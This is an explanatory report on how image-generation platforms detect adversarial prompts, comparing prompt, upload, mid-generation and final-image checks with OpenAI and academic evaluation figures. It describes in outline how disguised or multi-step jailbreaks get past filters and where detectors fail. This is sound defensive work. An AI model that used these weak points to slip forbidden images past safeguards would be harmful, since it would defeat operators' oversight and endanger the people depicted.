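# Detecting adversarial prompts to image generators in real time: how platforms do it, and the costs of continuous monitoring

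## What adversarial prompting is and what a platform can observe

Adversarial prompting means wording a request to an AI image generator, or splitting it into steps, so that the generator's safety checks miss that it asks for a forbidden image. Each company decides which images to forbid, usually including sexual pictures of real people, any sexual image of a child, and some violent or extremist material. Researchers often call a successful adversarial prompt a jailbreak. Detecting an adversarial prompt in real time means recognising it early enough to stop the image from reaching the person who asked for it. This is the job of the operator, the company that runs the generator or an app built on one.

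Software has to do nearly all of this work. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools alone, and the fastest setting produces an image in as little as six seconds.

### How a request becomes an image

The user types some text and may attach pictures. In ChatGPT and similar products, a chat model reads the text first and often rewrites it, usually to add detail that improves the picture. OpenAI tells developers that this revision happens automatically and returns the new wording to them in a field named "revised_prompt". Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents the same step for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. The generator may therefore receive different words from those the user typed, so an operator that checks only one version can miss content in the other.

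The chat model can also change the request itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes a "thinking" mode that can search the web before drawing and produce several images from one prompt. OpenAI also trained this mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. When the company ran prompts written to provoke violations, and before any filtering, 6.7% of the thinking-mode images broke its rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

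OpenAI's earlier generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching the text emerges. In 2025, OpenAI made image generation part of the GPT-4o chat model, which can also transform uploaded pictures (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*). OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that developers can also offer editing over several turns. A request in such a product therefore includes the latest message, any uploads and the earlier conversation. For example, an instruction to change someone's clothes may be fine for a cartoon but forbidden for a photograph of a classmate.

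Finally the finished picture goes to the user, who can download it.

Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a set of tests for image generators and their filters, reduce a protected system to three functions. A prompt check, Cp, takes the prompt p and returns 1 to allow it or 0 to block it. The generator, D, turns an allowed prompt into an image, D(p). An image check, Ci, then returns 1 or 0 for that image. The user receives a picture only if

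Cp(p) = 1 and Ci(D(p)) = 1.

Either the prompt check or the image check can stop a request on its own. Jin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the reworded prompt passes the prompt check, the generator draws something prohibited, the image check lets the result through, a separate judge finds the image harmful, and the image still matches what the attacker originally wanted.

Those later conditions are hard to meet. The researchers ran five attack methods against seven generators, each guarded by the same two checks. Two of the methods got about half or more of their prompts past both checks on every generator. But people who reviewed the images found that only 1.25% to 8% of those two methods' prompts had produced a harmful one, so a bypass rate can greatly overstate how often an attack produces harmful images. A likely reason for the gap is that wording vague enough to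 pass the prompt check is often too vague to make the generator draw the forbidden content.

Deployed systems keep the three-function model and add to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a pipeline in which a language model checks the request against company policy before the generator receives it. A separate monitor then examines all the text and uploaded images, and later the finished picture. The monitor is there partly because the three-function model treats p as a single piece of text, while a real request may combine a harmless sentence with a photograph that makes it harmful.

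### Open requests, disguised requests and accidents

An adversarial prompt is an attempt to get a banned image by disguising the request. The user words it to avoid whatever the checks respond to, or splits it into pieces that each look harmless. Other users ask for a banned image openly, perhaps because they don't know the rules or want to see what happens. Sometimes an innocent request also produces a banned image, as when a user asks for a beach scene and the generator adds unrequested nudity.

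Open requests for unsafe images, disguised requests, and harmless prompts that accidentally produce unsafe images call for different responses, though people often group them together as "unsafe prompts". A refusal is usually enough for an open request. A disguised request is also evidence about the account that sent it, since disguise takes effort. When a harmless prompt produces an unsafe image, the generator is at fault, so the operator should withhold the image but has no reason to penalize the user. Checking the prompt is of little use in that case because it contains nothing to detect.

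A prompt's wording does not always show whether a harmful result was accidental. In June 2026 the British security firm Mindgard reported that a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt led ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent pictures, a finding covered in B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). The altered text did not explicitly ask for such content, according to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*. Judged by the wording alone, the result was an accident, but the researchers had changed the prompt on purpose to see what the system would do. An operator looking at the same text from an unknown account could not have known that.

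Conversely, people who try to get a forbidden image often receive an acceptable one. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce violations, and the larger of its two models produced a safe picture for 77.0% of them. The share depends heavily on the subject. For sexual content it was only 10.4%, and the filters had to block nearly all the rest. OpenAI calls every prompt in that test "adversarial", whether or not the wording hides anything, so the figures describe attempts to break the rules in general.

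### Detecting content and detecting attacks

A content detector estimates whether a text asks for something forbidden, or whether an image contains it. It responds to features such as nudity, a real person's face or the apparent age of a body. An attack detector estimates whether someone built the request to get around the checks. It responds to strings of characters that no ordinary user would type, a near-copy of a request the system has just refused, or a series of small edits in the same direction.

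An attack detector and a content detector can't replace each other. A blunt request for a banned picture contains no disguise for an attack detector to find, while a well-disguised request may contain no words that a content detector has learned to flag. Whether a flag is a mistake also depends on what the operator is counting. Suppose someone sends a disguised request for a sexual image of a celebrity and the generator returns a harmless portrait. Flagging that request is a false alarm if the operator is counting forbidden images, but correct if it is counting attackers.

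Measurements by Jin and colleagues show that a tool's ability to catch openly worded unsafe requests can differ widely from its ability to catch adversarial prompts. A DistilBERT model, a small language classifier trained to spot unsafe text, caught 23.2% of openly worded requests about illegal activities and 98.2% of adversarial prompts. Google's text moderation service caught 93.2% and 83.5%, respectively. All the adversarial prompts came from a single attack method, which leaves non-dictionary words in the text, so a high score is weak evidence that a tool would catch subtler disguises. With those words removed, DistilBERT caught 95.2% of the adversarial prompts and Google's service caught 76.8%. An operator has to test for both abilities because it cannot infer one from the other.

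Content detection methods also differ by whether the image has been seen before. For known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), operators use hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified. For new images, they need a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to be abusive. OpenAI uses both on uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation*. Hash matching helps little with a generator's output, because a new image has no fingerprint on file.

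### What an operator can and cannot see

An outside researcher testing a generator sees only their own requests and the responses, and often cannot tell which check caused a refusal. The operator can see every user's requests, the rewritten prompts, the detectors' scores and the images that the filters withheld.

Blocked attempts are probably the most useful thing a platform can observe. A prompt that looks harmless by itself looks suspicious as the tenth variation on a request the system has refused nine times. The platform can also use the account's history, along with payment details and device signals that may link several accounts to one person. It can see less when the generator runs inside another company's app, where thousands of people can look like a single customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable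 label that lets OpenAI trace activity to one end user.

Only the operator can know how common adversarial prompts are. Published test results do not measure this, and OpenAI warns in both system cards that its figures do not represent production traffic. Outsiders have also known very little about the detectors. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. They welcome the evaluation figures that OpenAI released with its own classifier in November 2026 as a rare exception. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, even a safety engineer comparing detectors to buy typically cannot find out how a vendor's model works or how well it performs.

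No platform can observe a user's intent. A security tester and an abuser can send the same prompt, so the platform has to guess from context which one sent it.

A platform also can't see what happens to an image after a user downloads it. OpenAI attaches origin data in a standard format called C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks can help show where an image came from, but they don't tell OpenAI who is sharing it. OpenAI writes that there is "no single solution to provenance".

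Several of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, including versions of Stable Diffusion, are free to download. When someone runs one on a private computer, no platform receives the prompts, so real-time detection applies only to hosted services.

Platforms also agree to limit their view of some hosted traffic. Under OpenAI's zero-data-retention arrangement for businesses, content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Existing safeguards there evaluate each request individually, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. They therefore don't use the request history that exposes an attack spread over many prompts. OpenAI is developing a system that would look for patterns across related activity without revealing the prompts.

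### How to measure a detector

Most detectors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which it acts. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 20 are forbidden.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is forbidden, here 20 in 1,000 requests, or 2%. An operator looking for attacks would count adversarial prompts instead. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of forbidden requests that the detector flags, which is 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it flags, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are forbidden, which is 18 of 67, or about 27%.

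When permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate can be wrong nearly three out of four times it raises a flag, because even a small fraction of the permitted requests exceeds the number of forbidden ones it catches. On a test set of 1,000 requests, half of them forbidden, the same detector makes 450 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, for a precision of about 95%. Because precision depends so heavily on the prevalence of forbidden requests, an operator can infer very little about live traffic from a precision figure measured on a test set.

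Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the operator raises it, the detector might catch 15 of the 20 forbidden requests and wrongly flag 10 permitted ones. Precision rises to 60% and recall falls to 75%. A better detector can improve one without lowering the other. OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive images, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

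A single recall figure can hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the same classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the evaluation.

All of these measures also depend on correctly labelled examples. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, the annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant. A detector that correctly let those prompts through would have had lower recall under the original labels.

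## Placing checks before, during and after generation

An operator can step in at five points between the user's message and the finished picture. The chat model can refuse the request or change it. A prompt check can block the text, and an upload check can block an attached image. During generation, a detector can examine the partly generated image and stop the process. After generation, an image check can withhold the result. Later checks provide better evidence of what the user would receive, but the operator has used more time and computing power by then.

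### Refusal or rewriting by the chat model

A chat model that decides when to call the image generator has to read the user's message anyway, so refusing at this point takes almost no extra computation. The model also has the earlier conversation, which helps when a user spreads a request over several messages. Unlike a filter, it can send the generator a prompt for a permitted version of what the user wanted.

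OpenAI calls this a "safe completion" and credits it for the lower share of rule-breaking images in the thinking mode of Images 2.0. But thinking mode required a subscription starting at $20 a month, while all ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts, got the "instant" mode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. Someone probing the system from throwaway free accounts would therefore be using instant mode, where the filters have more rule-breaking images to catch.

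Other companies' products differ in the same way. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of several leading AI models, describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as quietly modifying risky prompts to make the pictures safer. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 mostly either blocks a request or lets it through unchanged, and the pictures that get past its filters tend to be highly toxic. On a shared set of test prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Rewriting can't be credited with the whole gap, because the two products differ in many other ways. Both scores are too low for an operator to do without filters.

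The chat model is vulnerable as a safeguard because its main job is to follow the user's instructions, so a user can try to argue it out of a refusal. An app that passes text straight to a generator doesn't have this layer.

### The prompt check

The prompt check examines only text, ideally both the user's prompt and the chat model's rewritten version. It is quick, and each request it blocks saves all the computation needed to generate an image. OpenAI used safety classifiers at this stage in Images 2.0 and describes checks by a language model in Images 2.5. The next section compares these types of detector.

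The prompt alone doesn't determine what a picture will contain, so any detector that reads only the prompt can misjudge it. A diffusion model gives a different picture for the same prompt when the starting noise changes, which depends on a number called the seed. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) had a language model write 7,640 prompts on unsafe themes and generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely downloadable generator. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, but only 54% of all the pictures were unsafe.

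Together, those figures mean that a prompt capable of producing an unsafe picture did so about six times in ten. A prompt check has to give the same answer every time, so blocking such a prompt stops, on average, four acceptable pictures for every six unsafe ones, while allowing it lets all six through. Better text analysis would not let the check predict which pictures will be unsafe. An operator may still want to block the prompt because of what the user was trying to do.

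Text detectors can also learn errors from their training examples. Liu and colleagues point out that in datasets labelled by prompt alone, any prompt containing a word such as "knife" tends to be labelled unsafe. That would include many harmless prompts about cooking.

### The upload check

An upload may be harmful only when combined with the accompanying instruction. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI describes classifiers that block forbidden uploads. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of uploads and prompts, aimed at malicious edits.

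An upload check runs before generation, so blocking a request at this stage also saves the computation needed to generate an image. But the operator has to check every picture that users attach, and nearly all of them are probably innocent.

An upload check can also determine how strict later checks are. In Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, a sign that an uploaded image may show a minor triggers stricter checks on anything the user generates from it, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). This suits an uncertain signal because blocking every family photograph would make the product useless to parents, whereas stricter checks on the resulting videos affect only a few of them.

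No detector can tell from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to its use. At Sora 2's launch, OpenAI largely avoided this problem by restricting uploads that showed photorealistic people. It also blocked videos of real people unless they had recorded their consent to the use of their likeness through a feature called cameo. Such restrictions mean an operator doesn't have to guess about consent, but they also block many legitimate edits.

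Upload checks for child abuse images also inherit the gaps in their training data. OpenAI's new classifier, which had low recall on images of Black children, was trained on past cases held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built on other collections, such as the British police database, to perform differently. An operator that switches vendors therefore can't assume that the gap will stay the same size or disappear.

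### Inspecting the half-made image

A diffusion model typically takes about 50 steps to turn noise into a picture, and the main contents are in place early. Liu and colleagues showed this by giving Stable Diffusion a prompt describing a bloody scene for the first step only, then switching to a prompt about a dog on grass. The finished picture still had blood in it. The layout is already taking shape after one step, even though the image still looks like static to a person.

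Their detector, Wukong, makes use of this by reading the image at step 10. It works as follows:

1. The generator runs nine full steps and most of the tenth, stopping just before its last "cross-attention" layer, the part of the network that links words to regions of the picture.
2. Wukong takes the unfinished image at that point and uses the generator's own cross-attention weights to measure how strongly each region matches seven concepts: illegal activity, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, harassment and shocking content.
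3. A small trained network turns the matches into seven probabilities, y₁ to y₇.
4. If max(y₁, …, y₇) > 0.5, the system abandons the image. Otherwise generation continues as normal.

Because Wukong checks the picture rather than the prompt, it can reach different results for two seeds of the same prompt. It was 94.5% accurate on the researchers' own test images, 85.8% on pictures made from the I2P prompts and 92.3% on a third set. The best text-only tool in the comparison, OpenAI's moderation service, scored about 75% to 76% on all three.

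Disguised prompts widened the gap. Liu and colleagues report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5. Across prompts from three attack methods, Wukong scored between 0.83 and 0.92, and OpenAI's text tool between 0.58 and 0.65. A list of banned words did worse than guessing because the attackers had removed the words on the list. The researchers call Wukong's drop in performance minimal, but that seems to understate the result on the largest set of adversarial prompts, where its AUC fell from 0.95 on undisguised prompts to 0.83.

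They also describe Wukong as comparable in accuracy to a check on the finished image, but they didn't run such a check for comparison. A vision-language model labelled the finished pictures, and its labels were treated as correct, so the accuracy figures measure how often Wukong agreed with a final image check of that kind. Wukong caught between 81% and 91% of the unsafe pictures, depending on the test set. An operator that removed its final check because of these results would let through many images that a vision-language model could have caught.

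The time saved is real but applies only to blocked requests. On the single graphics card used in the tests, setting up took 0.401 seconds, each full step 0.140, and the partial tenth step plus the classifier 0.241. A decision therefore took

0.401 + 9 × 0.140 + 0.241 ≈ 1.9 seconds.

Liu and colleagues compare this with more than 10 seconds for generating the whole picture and then classifying it. By their component times, 50 steps and the final decoding take about 7.9 seconds, so each early stop saves roughly 6 seconds of generation. The classifier adds 0.124 seconds to every permitted picture. If the operator keeps its final image check, the time saved equals the time added when Wukong stops about 2% of requests. Below that rate, Wukong adds more computing time than it saves, so the only reason to install it would be the extra detection.

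Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, look even earlier. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise it should remove, and their method feeds the prediction from step 5 of 50 into a small classifier. They trained the classifier only on openly worded unsafe prompts and ordinary captions, yet it scored 91.0% on open requests and 93.9% on disguised ones. They argue that disguising a request changes its wording a great deal, but the generator still moves toward much the same picture.

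The classifier behind that result could have learned partly to tell I2P's style of prompt from a photo caption, rather than unsafe prompts from safe ones. Its unsafe training prompts came from I2P, the collection in which Jin and colleagues' annotators judged more than a third of the prompts safe or irrelevant, and its safe training prompts were plain descriptions of photographs. A test built from the same two sources would not reveal this problem.

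#### Does this work on other kinds of generator?

Wukong requires a model that produces a series of unfinished images, with the main content already present in an early one, and that has a particular kind of cross-attention layer for reading that image. It performed almost identically on the three Stable Diffusion versions tested, which all meet these requirements, but all three use the same type of network, called a U-Net. Newer diffusion models often use a transformer instead, the design behind language models. These models also remove noise step by step, so the general idea should apply, but someone would have to build and train a new component to read the unfinished images, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work. Yang and colleagues' method needs only the predicted noise, so it might transfer more easily, though they developed it on a single U-Net model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

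Images are harder to check during generation when the generator doesn't use diffusion. Some of these generators produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes one word after another, so a half-made image may still be missing the forbidden part. A detector could still read the network's internal state for signs of what will appear, but neither paper offers evidence that this would work. OpenAI moved away from its DALL·E approach when it built image generation into GPT-4o, and its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 list no check during generation.

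A check that reads the unfinished image at the tenth step won't work on a diffusion model that finishes in eight, and stopping such a fast model halfway saves very little computation. Only the company running the model can read its unfinished images, so an app that buys pictures through another company's API has to rely on checks before and after generation.

### The final image check

The final check examines the picture the user is about to receive. It can catch accidents that no prompt check could have predicted, and clever wording does little to evade it unless the wording also changes the picture. However, the operator must generate the whole picture before checking it, and the check adds to the wait. As generators get faster, the check takes up a larger part of that wait. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced a cut of up to 50% in generation time, which does not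 shorten the check. A product that shows previews while the picture forms would need to check those too, because users see them before the final check. Thinking mode can also return up to eight pictures from one prompt, and each needs checking.

Many violations aren't visible in a picture the way nudity and gore are. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether it would draw infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert found a few that were accurate enough to possibly help. A detector trained on ordinary unsafe content can't be expected to flag a labeled diagram. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images, and its monitor applies that policy to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. The company tested the monitor on 772 such images and reports recall and precision comparable to those of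 its text systems, but doesn't give the figures.

Some violations depend on facts that the image doesn't show. A realistic portrait looks the same whether or not its subject agreed to it, and a fake news photograph may break the rules only because the event never happened. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI says that some deceptive content depends too much on context for classifiers to detect easily. OpenAI relies partly on marking where a video came from.

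### What two layers catch together

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, a prompt check and an image check together would have caught more violating images than either alone. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violations and had a separate grading model judge every picture ten times, taking the consensus. In instant mode, the grader found 685 violating images. OpenAI then worked out which of these each check would have caught on its own. The image check would have caught 87.3%, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%.

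Because thinking mode produced so few violating images, OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images and 464 violations. Subtraction gives the overlap between the checks in each mode.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
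| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if the checks failed independently | 20 (2.9%) | 56 (12.0%) |

The last row is the product of the two miss rates. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If the checks failed independently, both would miss 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9%, of the images. They actually both missed 3.9%, about a third more, so they appear to share some weaknesses. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught, but only 69% of those that the image check missed.

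The excess is only seven images, however, and a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in 20 even if the checks were independent. In thinking mode there is hardly any excess. Even a real overlap wouldn't necessarily mean that the two detectors share a flaw. If both catch nudity reliably but often miss financial scams, for example, their misses will coincide when the categories are pooled. In any case, an operator should run all the checks on the same images and count how many get past every check, rather than multiply the separate miss rates.

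The checks missed a larger share of violations in thinking mode because each check did worse there, especially the prompt check, whose recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. This is probably because the thinking model had already made the obvious requests safe, so the remaining violations came from subtler ones. Because prompts were run repeatedly, a single difficult prompt could also account for several of the 58 misses.

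In live use, the prompt check blocks some prompts before they produce an image, so the image check only handles the violations that remain. In instant mode, the prompt check would have stopped 529 of the 685 violations. The image check caught 129 of the other 156, or 83%. That rate is a better guide than the headline 87.3% to what the image check adds after a prompt check.

#### Where the 99.1% comes from

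OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the instant-mode prompts (3,085 of 3,112) led to a "safe output", meaning that the picture either broke no rule or would have been caught. But 2,427 of those pictures broke no rule, so instant mode would have scored 78.0% with every filter switched off. Thinking mode would have scored 93.3%.

The calculation is easier to follow as a formula. If v is the share of pictures that violate the rules and r is the share of violations that the checks catch, then

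safe output = 1 − v × (1 − r).

The measure is 1 − 0.220 × 0.039 for instant mode and 1 − 0.067 × 0.125 for thinking mode. Both come to about 99%, even though the checks missed three times as large a share of the violations in thinking mode. The measure is useful for judging a whole product, because it rises when the generator draws fewer bad pictures. It is nearly useless for judging the filters alone, because an operator that attached the same filters to a less cautious generator could get a much worse result.

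The 99.1% also doesn't account for acceptable pictures blocked by mistake, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 acceptable pictures the checks would have blocked. The grader is also an AI model, so any kind of violation that both it and the image check overlook counts as a safe output.

### Results for Images 2.5 and the arrival of animation

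For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports outcomes for each prompt instead of recall for each layer. Each test prompt ends in a safe picture, a blocked one, or an unsafe one that the user would have seen. Unsafe pictures got through for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, the two models in the release. The rate for Images 2.0, which OpenAI ran through the same test as a baseline, was 1.64%.

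| | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe shown | Flare: unsafe shown | Images 2.0: unsafe shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
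| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The overall rate hides differences between categories. When Sunburst generated an unsafe image, the filters stopped it about 99% of the time for sexual prompts but only about 78% for wrongdoing. This fits the idea that checks work best when the violation is plainly visible.

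None of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts where the systems had different outcomes, and measures whether the split between them is more lopsided than chance would produce. Even a fourfold drop in the sexual category, from 2.07% to 0.52%, wasn't significant because the counts were so small. Those percentages would correspond to about 193 prompts, with four unsafe pictures from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. Even if all the disagreements favoured Sunburst, there would be only three, and three disagreements would all favour the same system by chance a quarter of the time.

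Some other differences did pass the test. Sunburst and Flare both produced safe pictures for a larger share of the prompts than Images 2.0, and needed fewer blocks. OpenAI made about 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so up to three would be expected to pass by chance, but 12 did. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Sunburst and Flare generate safe pictures more often, but the evidence that fewer unsafe pictures reach users is suggestive at best.

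These rates are comparable only between models in the same card. In the Images 2.0 card, 27 of 3,112 instant-mode pictures (0.87%) were unsafe and uncaught. Sunburst's 1.09% is higher than that, but lower than the 1.64% OpenAI got when it retested Images 2.0 for the newer card. Something about the test had changed, perhaps the prompts, the grading or the filters around the older model, and OpenAI doesn't explain what. It does caution that the newer card's results apply only to its fixed set of prompts and the configurations tested, and that the automatic labels may contain errors.

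Images 2.6 followed in November 2026 with its own system card, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The new version can also make animated GIFs, which make the final check harder. A forbidden image may appear in only one frame, or a scene may be sexual or violent only because of the movement, so checking a single frame can miss it. Live video is even harder to check because there is no finished file to hold back.

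OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 check finished videos by scanning the frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. To test them, the company generated videos with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, so that refusals by the generator would not affect the score. Depending on the category, the filters caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of the unsafe videos and let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report both kinds of error.

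## Choosing a detector

A check's position in the pipeline limits what it can examine, but how much it catches depends on the type of detector. Platforms can use five types to evaluate a prompt.

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings tend to be forbidden, so it can flag a prompt that contains no listed term. A commercial moderation API usually runs a classifier too, but the vendor trains it and chooses the categories of harm. A large language model can compare a prompt with a written policy, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining a model. Methods in the fifth family examine the generator's internal representation of the prompt, which is the set of numbers that guides image generation.

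### Twelve detectors on the same prompts

Jin and colleagues tested twelve detectors from the first four families on 15,750 prompts. The 10,000 harmless ones came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that users gave to Stable Diffusion. Another 3,750 were harmful, mostly from I2P, DiffusionDB, Reddit and Discord. The remaining 2,000 were adversarial, all from the attack method mentioned earlier. They had five people label the material and accepted a label when at least three agreed.

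In the table below, recall on harmful prompts is the average of the published figures for nine types of harm, weighted by the number of prompts of each type. "Cleaned" adversarial prompts have had their non-dictionary words removed.

| Detector | Recall: harmful and adversarial together | Recall: harmful | Recall: adversarial | Recall: adversarial, cleaned | False positive rate | Time per prompt |
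|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15.6% | 17% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% | 1 ms |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 77% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 14.6% | 18 ms |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 46% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% | 17 ms |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 40.7% | 21% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 1.1% | 31 ms |
| Azure text moderation | 32.4% | 17% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 0.24% | not given |
| Google text moderation | 75.9% | 74% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% | not given |
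| OpenAI omni-moderation | 43.8% | 30% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.14% | not given |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,373 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% | not given |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 69% | 97.1% | 84.1% | 6.7% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 89% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% | not given |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 84% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 28.7% | not given |

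No detector is best on every measure. GPT-4o-mini caught nearly twice as many unsafe prompts as OpenAI's moderation API, but it flagged about one in seven harmless prompts, compared with one in 700 for the API. DistilBERT is a reasonable compromise for its size. It took 17 milliseconds and caught more unsafe prompts than the OpenAI and Azure APIs, but it also raised more false alarms.

Most of the detectors did better on the adversarial prompts than on the ordinary harmful ones. This is only slightly reassuring, because the harmful set includes subjects that some products aren't designed to detect. OpenAI's API caught 69.7% of the sexual prompts but only 5.1% of those involving copyright, which isn't among its categories. It caught just 3.5% of the harassment prompts, even though harassment is one of its categories, probably because it looks for text that harasses someone, and a request for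 a picture of bullying doesn't do that.

Three rows of the published results contain an inconsistency. Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a detector judged correctly, should equal

(5,750 × recall + 10,000 × (1 − false positive rate)) / 15,750.

This calculation gives 75.2% for Azure (the paper reports 76.3%), 85.1% for Google (reported as 82.6%) and 63.5% for Llama Guard 3 (reported as 68.1%). The other nine rows match. The results by type of harm reproduce the overall recall for Azure and Google, so it is mainly their accuracy and false positive rates that are in doubt. Llama Guard 3 flagged nothing, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a fair measure of the model.

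Several of these products are also out of date. Microsoft has deprecated the Content Moderator service tested here in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. Meta has followed Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4, and OpenAI has followed GPT-4o with GPT-5 and later models. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to what an operator could buy today. The broad differences between families of detectors will probably last longer, since they come from how each kind works.

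#### A cautious detector is not always a weak one

OpenAI's API missed more than half of the unsafe prompts, even though its AUC of 0.933, the highest of the twelve detectors, shows that it ranked unsafe prompts above harmless ones very well. Many unsafe prompts scored below its high default threshold. An operator could catch far more of them by applying a lower threshold to the API's raw scores. NSFW-Text-Classifier had almost the same AUC, 0.923, but nearly twice the recall, because it flags prompts much more readily. Differences between detectors' default decisions therefore partly reflect where their makers set the thresholds.

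The GPT-4o models don't offer this choice in the form tested. Jin and colleagues asked them to reply only "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", so there is no score to apply a threshold to. For a yes-or-no detector, the AUC is just

(recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2,

which for GPT-4o-mini comes to (0.840 + 0.862) / 2 = 0.851, the reported figure. It describes one setting, whereas the 0.933 for OpenAI's API covers every possible threshold.

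### Word lists and the prompts they fit

The word list had only 15.6% recall in that test, but a word list was the best single filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories and attached five filters in turn to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated two pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as risky if either picture showed the forbidden content. Lower figures in the table are better.

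| Filter | All 14 categories | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Logos | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 84.6% | 73.7% | 91.4% |
| Word list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% | 1.3% | 11.0% | 62.7% | 30.7% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | 17.2% | 81.6% | 73.7% | 91.2% |
| Q16 image classifier | 51.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 72.0% | 75.7% |
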